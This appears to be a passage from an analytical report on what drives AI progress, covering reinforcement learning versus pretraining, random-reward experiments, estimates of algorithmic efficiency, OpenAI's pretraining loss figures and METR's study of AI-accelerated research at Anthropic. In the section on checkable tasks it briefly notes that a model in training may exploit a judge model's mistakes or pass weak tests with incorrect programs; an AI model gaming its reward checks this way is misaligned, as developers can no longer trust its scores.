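Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training would change the result. ProRL (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues' summary, the trained model found solution strategies beyond those of the original model.

Cheng and colleagues found that training can raise or lower pass@k. Mathematics training raised a Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 with one attempt but lowered its score with 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, the score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

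However, they also showed that a model can reach a higher pass@1,024 without learning a new strategy. If a valid strategy it already has succeeds 0.01% of the time, the model will probably fail in all 1,024 attempts. Raising that rate to 1% makes at least one success almost certain.

They looked for new strategies more directly by classifying the approaches in 16 attempts at each of 240 questions. Training reduced the average number of approaches per question from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's attempts followed an approach that never appeared in the original model's attempts at the same question. Some of those approaches may still have been available to the original model, because an approach that it uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

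Two other results have the same problem. In *KARL* (2026), an agent trained with reinforcement learning did better with two attempts than the model it started from did with 16. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying reinforcement learning to partly pretrained models raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school-level mathematics. Neither result contradicts the findings of Yue and colleagues, who often saw the original model overtake the trained one only at larger values of k.

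Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined 20 publicly available models trained with reinforcement learning and divided each change in score into three parts:

- **Finishing** is the change from answering before the token limit more or less often.
- **Reliability** is the change from being right more or less often in attempts that finish.
- **Reach** is the gain from problems that the original model answered wrongly in all eight attempts, minus the loss from problems that the trained model did.

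At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the changes. The original models could often solve the same problems with more tokens, so much of this improvement did not come from new knowledge. On problems where training had helped at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the originals 44%, but the originals reached 80% when Yang raised the limit to 64,000. When the original models already had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain from training was in reliability.

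Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and about five (3.5%) held up when Yang resampled or read the answers. Yang also tested ProRL v2, a later version of the project that had reported new strategies. By Yang's main measure, all of ProRL v2's gain on physics at its training limit came from finishing.

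Yang's study is a single-author preprint, and all 20 models were built from models that could already reason at length. The 20 had trained mostly on competition mathematics, so they may have had little opportunity to learn new physics. Still, the result agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding and extends it to a kind of model they had barely tested.

### Where elicitation ends

The answer also depends on what counts as a new ability. A model may know two techniques and never combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes experiments in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills they already had and use the combination in new settings. It also cites work suggesting that models gain less from the training if they don't already check their work, backtrack and set intermediate goals. If so, a base model's test score may be a poor guide to how much it will improve.

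On long tasks, greater reliability can look like a new ability. Suppose a model must get all 100 steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts, and its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is under 1%. No one could use this model for the whole task, even though it can do every step. Raising its success rate per step to 99% would let it complete the task 37% of the time, and raising it to 99.9% would let it do so 90% of the time.

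The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mainly elicits existing abilities when small, openly available models train on mathematics. The evidence is much weaker for frontier models, which use far more reinforcement learning on longer and more varied tasks, and which outside researchers can't compare with their base models. If elicitation fully explains the gains in frontier models too, then pretraining supplied the abilities and reinforcement learning made them reliable, so it would be misleading to attribute the whole gain to either one.

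### When random rewards work

A higher score after training doesn't prove that the model learned from the rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained a model called Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. The abstract of the first version gives these gains on MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
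|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among the model's own attempts | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with only one training problem | 26.0 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (rewards assigned at random) | 21.4 |
| The required format | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues found a gain of 29.1 points with correct rewards and 21.4 points with random rewards, so feedback about correctness seems to have added only about 8 points. Without the random-reward comparison, they might have credited the whole gain to that feedback.

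One explanation is clipping, which limits how much an update can raise a token's probability. If the limit is 20% of the current probability, a token at 2% can rise only to 2.4%, but a token at 90% has a ceiling of 108%, which it can never reach. Training with random rewards can therefore still favour what the model already tends to do. *Spurious Rewards* proposes that this strengthened a useful habit from pretraining, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, identifies the habit as reasoning in the style of computer code.

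The review describes two competing explanations for why models can improve under random rewards. The first is contamination, since a model that saw the test problems during pretraining might recall the answers better after almost any further training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The second explanation is that strong models can improve under random rewards for reasons unrelated to contamination. The evidence for this is that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

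Results varied widely between models. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and even Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of logic puzzle. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards with clipping mainly make a model's answers less varied, which can help or hurt depending on whether its most likely answers are good.

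The prompts used in training also matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training a model on strings of random tokens with random rewards. The outcome still differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string.

A simpler cause is a starting score that understates the original model's ability. If a researcher tests the original model with an unsuitable prompt, training may appear to improve its reasoning when it only teaches the model to answer in the expected form. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including Shao and colleagues', with official or standardised results and found discrepancies.

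To attribute a gain to reinforcement learning, a researcher therefore needs to compare the trained model with the original model, well prompted, and with one trained on random rewards, using a benchmark newer than the training data. Yang's results suggest also giving both the trained and original models enough tokens to finish their answers. Few published gains pass all of these checks, and outsiders can't run them on the leading companies' models.

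### Why checkable tasks improve most

Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably improve skills outside its training tasks. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding, but not its performance on every other task. In their theory, training strengthens strategies that work on the training problems, and it helps with another task only if those strategies also work there.

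If skills transfer only partly, developers need rewards for each kind of work, and good rewards are much easier to get in some fields than others. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. A program can check a mathematical answer almost instantly. If an expert had spent ten minutes judging each attempt, the judging would have taken more than 400 years of full-time work.

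Developers can train another model to act as the judge, but the model in training may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. For general questions, DeepSeek used a judge trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. It warned that too much training on such scores may lead to reward hacking, and it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. Incomplete automatic checks have the same weakness, because an incorrect program can pass a weak set of tests. According to *ScaleBox* (2026), the quality and scalability of the check strictly limit the benefit of this kind of training.

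The model must also be able to try the same task many times from the same starting point. This is easy when the task is solving an equation or working on a copy of some software, but nearly impossible when it is a business negotiation or a year-long research project. GRPO can't learn from a single attempt because there is no other attempt to compare it with. These limits probably help explain why METR found rapid progress on tasks that a program can score and weaker performance on work that requires judgment.

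## Statistical studies of the historical record

Experiments can isolate a cause, but outside researchers can't afford to repeat a frontier training run with one ingredient removed. They can study the models that developers have already released. In a typical study, researchers record each model's performance, training compute and release date, and fit a formula such as

performance = k × ln(compute) + g × (years since the start) + error.

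The constant k measures how much performance rises with compute, and g measures how much it rises each year among models trained with the same compute. A developer could have matched one year's gain of g by multiplying compute by e^(g/k), so this factor is the yearly compute-efficiency gain. Researchers usually call it algorithmic progress, but it includes every gain that measured compute doesn't explain. Better training text and better design both raise it, as does any compute the researchers failed to count.

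### Growth in compute and spending

Most of the figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November. The two company figures come from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models (since 2020) | 5× |
| Cost of training | 3.5× |
| AI chip performance per dollar (since 2023) | 1.49× |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter (since 2024) | 2.5× |
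| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× |

Multiplying the growth in training costs by the growth in chip performance per dollar gives 5.2, close to the measured growth in training compute, although the periods differ. Most of the increase therefore came from higher spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Costs seem to have grown more slowly in the past. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that they had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of the leading systems grew about 2.5-fold a year, because the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year.

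The world's total stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. New capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown more slowly since. Bogaart and colleagues mention signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Training runs have been growing about twice as fast each year as the supply of new chips. They can do so for a while by using a larger share of the chips or running for longer, but not indefinitely.

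The best models have not always used the most compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. By Epoch's rough estimate, a developer who had been spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now cut pretraining to $20 million and get the same performance. OpenAI applied these methods to a smaller model, probably because using them on one as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time and too many experiments.

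Epoch's estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, while fivefold annual growth would have meant 56 times as much. The fivefold trend describes the largest training runs, so it may not describe the models with the highest scores.

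### Dividing the credit for effective compute

Effective compute combines scale and efficiency in one number. If a developer's physical compute grows fourfold in a year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of three, then effective compute grows by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12. The developer can now match the performance that 12 times last year's compute would have achieved with last year's methods.

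The shares of this twelvefold growth again come from logarithms. Compute supplies

ln 4 / ln 12 = 1.386 / 2.485 ≈ 56%,

and efficiency supplies the other 44%. Without logarithms the shares don't add up. Removing the growth in compute would leave a threefold gain, 75% less than before, and removing the growth in efficiency would leave a fourfold gain, 67% less.

Compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year, an estimate that is fairly secure over the long run. Almost all the disagreement is about how quickly algorithms have improved.

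### Estimates from loss and from benchmarks

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the factor of three, which Gundlach and colleagues later tried to explain with ablations. It covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known losses on Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection. Ho and colleagues began with the Chinchilla formula and replaced the number of parameters N and tokens D with effective amounts, which grow exponentially with the publication date even if N and D stay the same. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of compute efficiency.

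Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency per year. They also concluded that growing compute had contributed more to progress than better algorithms over the period they studied.

"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" compared about 90 versions of its scaling formula by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. The estimated overall rate of progress was fairly stable, but small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of the estimated gain from better use of data to better use of parameters. Versions in which the scaling exponents differed or changed over time predicted almost as well as the preferred one. The historical data therefore can't settle whether efficiency gains grow with scale, as Gundlach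 and colleagues' experiments suggest.

Loss on Wikipedia articles is a poor measure of recent progress, especially from post-training. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) instead used the method behind the ECI to combine 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single ability score for each model. To measure the benefit of compute, they compared models of different sizes within each of three LLaMA families from Meta, because models in a family share a training recipe. The ability gained per unit increase in the natural log of compute, k, averaged 0.168. Among the best models at each date, excluding distilled ones, efficiency improvements alone added 0.297 points a year. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

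The uncertainty is very large. The central estimate was 4 with LLaMA 2's value of k, 5 with the original LLaMA's and 20 with LLaMA 3.1's, and the full range across the families was 1 to 50. The team also looked for a break in the trend and found that the frontier seemed to speed up in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year. This is only suggestive, because the same procedure found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

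Estimating efficiency gains from time horizons gives a lower figure. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that the horizon grows roughly as compute to the power of 0.454. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year. With compute alone, that growth would require 3.3^(1/0.454), or about 14 times as much compute each year. If compute grew fourfold, efficiency gains must account for the remaining factor of about 3.4. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker calculated 3.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 37. The exponent is based on models from only two families, and most of the horizons used to derive it were estimated from other benchmarks.

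### Differences between companies

The formula for loss assumes that all developers are equally efficient at a given date, which is false. If the companies with the best methods also buy the most compute, a regression may attribute to compute some of the gains that came from their methods. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the 2024 estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

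Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate company-specific technique from progress that all developers shared. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and excluded reasoning models because the compute used for reasoning was unknown. Performance was the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, corrected for guessing. If p is that score, their formula is

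ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + remainder.

Ten times more compute multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^0.79, or 2.2, so any other effect of size x has the same effect on the odds as multiplying compute by 10^(x/0.79). The period effect rose by 0.69 between the first period, centred on early 2023, and the last, centred on late 2024. This corresponds to a shared efficiency gain of 7.5-fold, or about 3.5-fold a year.

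Companies differed by more than this. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Among models from the same company, after adjusting for release period, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

The evidence for secret techniques is strongest for companies known for small models. The estimated effects for OpenAI and Anthropic were 0.81 and 0.74, but their standard errors were 0.69 and 0.66, so the data are compatible with no advantage. Microsoft's effect was estimated precisely, but its Phi models are known for being trained on synthetic text, and the calculation doesn't count the compute used to train the models that generated it.

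Mertens and colleagues studied the frontier by comparing the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 on the log-odds scale. Extra compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7, company technique +0.3 and model-specific factors −1.3 (the figures are rounded). They concluded that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier.

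That conclusion depends heavily on which two models are compared. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the calculation uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If GPT-4.5 used no more than that, and the rest of the formula stayed the same, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to at most 2.2. The choice of Llama 2 70B as the starting point also matters, because OpenAI had already released the stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. By that outside estimate, compute would have grown 5,000-fold in the roughly 19 months between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, while Epoch's trend for frontier models implies about 13-fold growth.

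Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the doubtful outside estimates and still found that compute was the main source of frontier gains. This addresses the problem with GPT-4.5, but a sample of mostly open models still starts well below the true frontier.

### The falling cost of existing abilities

Catch-up estimates measure how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance falls after a model first reaches that level. Researchers choose a level, find later models that reached it with less compute, and draw a trend line through them. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, made such an estimate in 2025. Epoch AI reports his median estimate as a 16-fold fall per year and his overall guess as 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

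These trend lines often pass through only a few points, so they can produce absurd results. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models implies that efficiency improves fivefold each month, or more than 200 million times (5^12) in a year.

Distillation, training a model to imitate a stronger one, is an important reason why developers catch up quickly. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the compute that major developers needed to score 15% fell about 50-fold between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B. However, Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training the smaller version to imitate the original, and the 50-fold figure leaves out the larger model's compute. When small developers were included, the compute needed fell 8,000-fold.

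A distilled model can match an existing ability with little compute, but distillation doesn't by itself let a developer surpass the best model with the same compute. Multiplying a catch-up rate by the growth in compute would therefore overstate how fast the best models improve. Catch-up rates are more useful for estimating how soon others will be able to afford to reproduce a dangerous ability.

| Estimate | Measure | Efficiency gain per year | Range given |
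|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss, pretraining only | 3× | 1.5 to 64× (with later data) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5× | 2 to 37× |
| Mertens and colleagues | One benchmark, shared progress only | about 3.5× | none |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmarks at the frontier | 6× | 1 to 50× |
| Scher | Catch-up to a fixed level | 16× | 2 to 200× (around a guess of 20×) |

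Much of the remaining difference comes from post-training. The loss study excludes it. The benchmark studies capture some of its effect on scores, but developers rarely publish how much compute it takes, so when a reasoning model scores higher without a matching increase in recorded compute, the whole gain counts as efficiency. Developers also train models on the kinds of questions that benchmarks contain, which can raise the estimates without an equal improvement in ordinary use.

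A simpler comparison also suggests fast progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored far higher on MMLU, which implies a gain of two to five times a year. The researcher who wrote Epoch's review and led the loss and benchmark studies now guesses about 10-fold a year with post-training included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. A gain of several times a year seems likely, but the data don't support a much more precise estimate.

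### Why compute and time are hard to separate

Better data on post-training would help, but a more basic problem is that training compute and release dates rise together. If every model had fit the same constant yearly growth rate in compute exactly, its release date would determine its compute, and no regression could tell their effects apart.

For example, the ability score at the benchmark study's frontier rose by 0.55 points a year. If compute grew fourfold each year, it contributed k × ln 4 points of that annual gain, where k is the number of points gained per unit increase in the natural log of compute. The rest is attributed to efficiency.

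| Assumed value of k | Points from compute | Points left over | Implied efficiency gain | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (LLaMA 2) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 3.9× | 50% |
| 0.168 (average) | 0.23 | 0.32 | 6.6× | 42% |
| 0.12 (LLaMA 3.1) | 0.17 | 0.38 | 24× | 30% |

All three rows fit the frontier equally well. A modest change in the assumed benefit of compute changes the efficiency gain by a factor of six.

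To estimate k, researchers need models that depart from the trend, such as small models released late, or families like LLaMA whose models differ in size but not in release date. But small recent models are often distilled, and Whitfill and colleagues point out that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had more parameters but no extra data. Developers normally increase both when they scale up, so comparisons within the family probably understate how useful compute is in practice. When Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this, the relation between compute and time horizon became straighter.

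The most important compute figures are also missing or estimated. Mertens and colleagues found total training data for only 291 models. In addition, 770 of the entries they took from a public leaderboard were built on 211 base models, so many entries share the same pretraining. The sample therefore contains much less independent information than 809 separately pretrained models would provide.

Estimates of the efficiency gain can vary greatly with the choice of models. For 122 models from major developers, Mertens and colleagues' coefficients imply a shared gain of only 2.2-fold over the whole period, which is statistically indistinguishable from no gain. For the half of those models that used the most compute, the coefficients imply a gain of about 51-fold.

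Released models are a selected sample of the models companies train. A company has little reason to release a small model that is worse than last year's, so the small models that appear are unusually efficient, which inflates estimates of algorithmic progress. Companies may also hold back large models that disappoint, which makes adding compute look like a more reliable way to improve models than it is. Only the companies have the records of abandoned training runs that researchers would need to determine which bias is larger.

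### What "x% of progress was scale" can mean

The share of progress attributed to scale depends on what is being measured, so even a perfect regression would not give a single figure. In Mertens and colleagues' main formula, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores among all 809 models, many of which came out at about the same time. It accounts for 88% of GPT-4.5's score, though this figure also depends on what counts as a starting level of performance. It accounts for more than 100% of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, because the model-specific contribution was negative.

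The accounting for effective compute gives other answers. If compute grows fourfold a year, compute's share of the growth is 56% when efficiency grows threefold, 44% when it grows sixfold and 33% when it grows 16-fold. Anyone who gives a percentage should therefore specify the measure of performance, the period, and whether the comparison is between frontier models or models at a fixed level. The share also depends on whether an invention that helps mainly at large scale, like the transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, counts as an algorithm or as a benefit of compute.

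Researchers also need compute to discover better methods, so shares of past progress do not predict what would happen if compute grew more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues model algorithms as improving in proportion to the growth of compute for experiments, and assume that human or AI researchers are never the limiting factor. If compute growth fell by half on a logarithmic scale, from fourfold to twofold a year, effective compute would grow 28% more slowly under the simple accounting. In their model, growth in time horizons would slow by 50%, or by about 45% if the number of researchers also matters and keeps growing as before.

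## Measurements from inside OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies know many things that the statistical studies had to estimate, such as how well each base model predicts text and how much compute was used to train it. Outsiders saw some of this information in November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 and METR reported on 11 weeks of access to internal data at Anthropic.

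### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI released its figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The figures are log-perplexity, or loss, on code from the company's internal codebase that it keeps out of the training data. Pachocki chose this dataset because OpenAI now relies on it most to judge progress in pretraining. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter, thezvi, that Microsoft then tested its own base model, MAI-2 Base, on the same dataset.

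| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability of the actual token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

The last two columns assume natural logarithms, and the average is a geometric mean. If OpenAI used base-2 logarithms, the probabilities for its three models would be 50%, 53% and 59%.

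Small differences in loss per token add up over a long text. A model at 0.76 has 0.15 less loss per token than GPT-4, or 15 less over 100 tokens. It therefore gives a typical 100-token stretch of code about e^15, or 3.3 million, times the probability that GPT-4 does. That doesn't make it 3.3 million times more useful, since some of the gain may come from trivial things like formatting.

Pachocki argues that this one number largely describes what models can do. He thinks pretraining creates abilities and later training elicits them, which is one side of the dispute about reinforcement learning. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of a chain of thought. Models with losses below 0.8 had major new abilities in computer security and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematics problems for more than a year, and the breakthroughs began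 when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76.

Mowshowitz believes this account but points out that it doesn't show the lower loss caused the breakthroughs, because so many things improve at once. The new model may also have had more reinforcement learning or reasoned for longer. OpenAI could test this by giving an older base model the same post-training and the same problems.

### Almost three years of flat loss

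The strongest evidence against relying on loss alone is in OpenAI's own chart. According to Mowshowitz, it shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The ECI rose by about 28 points between those two models, more than half of its total rise since GPT-4. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases a model's abilities without lowering its loss.

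GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have similar losses. GPT-5.5 is far more capable than GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, so most of that difference must come from something other than how well their base models predict code.

Pretraining research could have kept advancing despite the flat loss, with OpenAI reaching the same loss using less and less compute. If efficiency improved threefold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated from older models, the compute needed would have fallen about twentyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4.5, which was larger, reached a lower loss, so OpenAI seems to have been choosing cheaper models rather than running into a limit.

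The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and fell steeply during 2026. Microsoft describes its 0.819 as roughly level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2's loss is well below GPT-5.2's, and the loss of OpenAI's next internal model is lower still.

The size of this advance depends on the floor, which Pachocki says OpenAI doesn't know. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 removes 21% of the loss above the floor if the floor is 0.2, and 37% if it is 0.5. Under Chinchilla's published formula, ten times as much compute removes about 29% of the loss above the floor, so these reductions would take roughly 5 and 21 times as much effective compute. OpenAI's models may well follow a different curve, but even if the curve were known, the unknown floor would make this estimate very uncertain. Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in ability as models approach the floor.

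### Doubts about OpenAI's figures

OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz is concerned that the chart may not correct for this. Suppose the old tokeniser splits a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one splits it into 900 longer tokens. GPT-4's total loss on the file would be 1,000 × 0.91 = 910. A later model with the same loss per token would have a total loss of 900 × 0.91 = 819, so it would predict the file better even though an uncorrected chart would show no progress.

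An uncorrected change of this kind would therefore hide some of the improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 if OpenAI kept the newer tokeniser throughout. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggests that companies may need to report bits per byte instead:

bits per byte = (loss / ln 2) × (number of tokens / number of bytes).

If the file in the example has 4,000 bytes, GPT-4 scores 0.328 and the later model 0.295, so the improvement becomes visible. Microsoft didn't need this correction because MAI-2 uses OpenAI's tokeniser.

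Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. A small sample may not represent code in general. However, every model predicts the same files, so the files' difficulty affects all the scores, and chance alone is unlikely to produce a long, steady fall.

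The choice of code seems a more serious problem. Training on more code would lower this loss without making a model better at anything else. If the files include code that OpenAI's earlier models wrote, later models might also predict it well because they write in a similar style. Pachocki left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because, given what they were trained on, their ability to predict code is a poor measure of their general ability. He also acknowledges that companies train on different mixtures of text and test on different datasets, and that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Even so, he proposes common limits on AI development based partly on perplexity.

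Publishing the same measurement on ordinary prose, scientific papers and several kinds of code would answer some of these doubts. If the loss on all of them was flat until late 2025 and then fell steeply, the pattern would be unlikely to be an artefact of one codebase.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how quickly Anthropic is improving its models and how much AI contributes to the pace. It covers work from 12 August to 29 October. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, and historical data on the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning. METR also saw internal surveys, code statistics and spending on AI agents, and conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic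 withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Considering all the evidence, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the pace were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

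Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Outsiders therefore couldn't have found METR's figure from released models alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of the unreleased models by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October.

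METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Compute was still contributing to progress, but it was growing at the same rate as before, so something else must have sped up.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

"Twice as fast" means twice as many index points per year, and those points may not all represent equal progress. The index also consists mostly of tasks with checkable answers, which METR lists as one reason it might be overestimating the acceleration. METR also says that index growth has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

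METR acknowledges that the earlier rate may also have been unusually low. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of capabilities it examined, apparently because of reasoning models. Their scores jumped once and then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. METR's baseline covers the period when Anthropic moved to reasoning models.

Suppose Anthropic improved its models at a rate of 1 for the first 11 months of the baseline and 2.5 for the remaining 8. The average rate would be 1.63, so continuing at 2.5 would look like a 1.5-fold acceleration, even if AI did no research. The one-off jump would raise the baseline and reduce this effect. METR says that causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025.

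However, METR's researchers hadn't expected a large acceleration, because they thought diminishing returns and the dependence on compute would probably prevent one unless other inputs grew remarkably fast. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. After seeing the internal data, most of the METR staff on the project came to believe in a doubling, though they still disagreed among themselves. Their change of mind gives the conclusion some additional weight.

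### How much of it was due to AI

According to Infobae, METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. The rest would come from factors such as better human research.

AI can account for most of the acceleration without accounting for most of the progress. Suppose the old rate of progress was 1 and the new rate is 2. If AI caused 80% of the increase, it added 0.8, and the rate without it would have been 1.2. AI then accounts for 40% of Anthropic's current progress and makes that progress about 1.7 times faster than it would otherwise be.

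Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly speeds up research by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR also found no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information.

### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

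Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an earlier median of 2 times in February, with Claude Opus 4.6, and a later average of 4 times with Claude Mythos. Todd and Greenblatt both doubt that figure, and Greenblatt thinks the true factor for labour productivity is nearer 1.6.

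METR treats the October polls as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had asked Anthropic what the question was and how long people spent answering it. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size and framing and noted that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

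People may also confuse speed with value. In a METR (2026) survey, 349 technical workers estimated that AI made them three times as fast at the median but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. These estimates can differ because AI can greatly speed up tasks that matter little. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about an earlier METR study in which software engineers had greatly overestimated the benefit.

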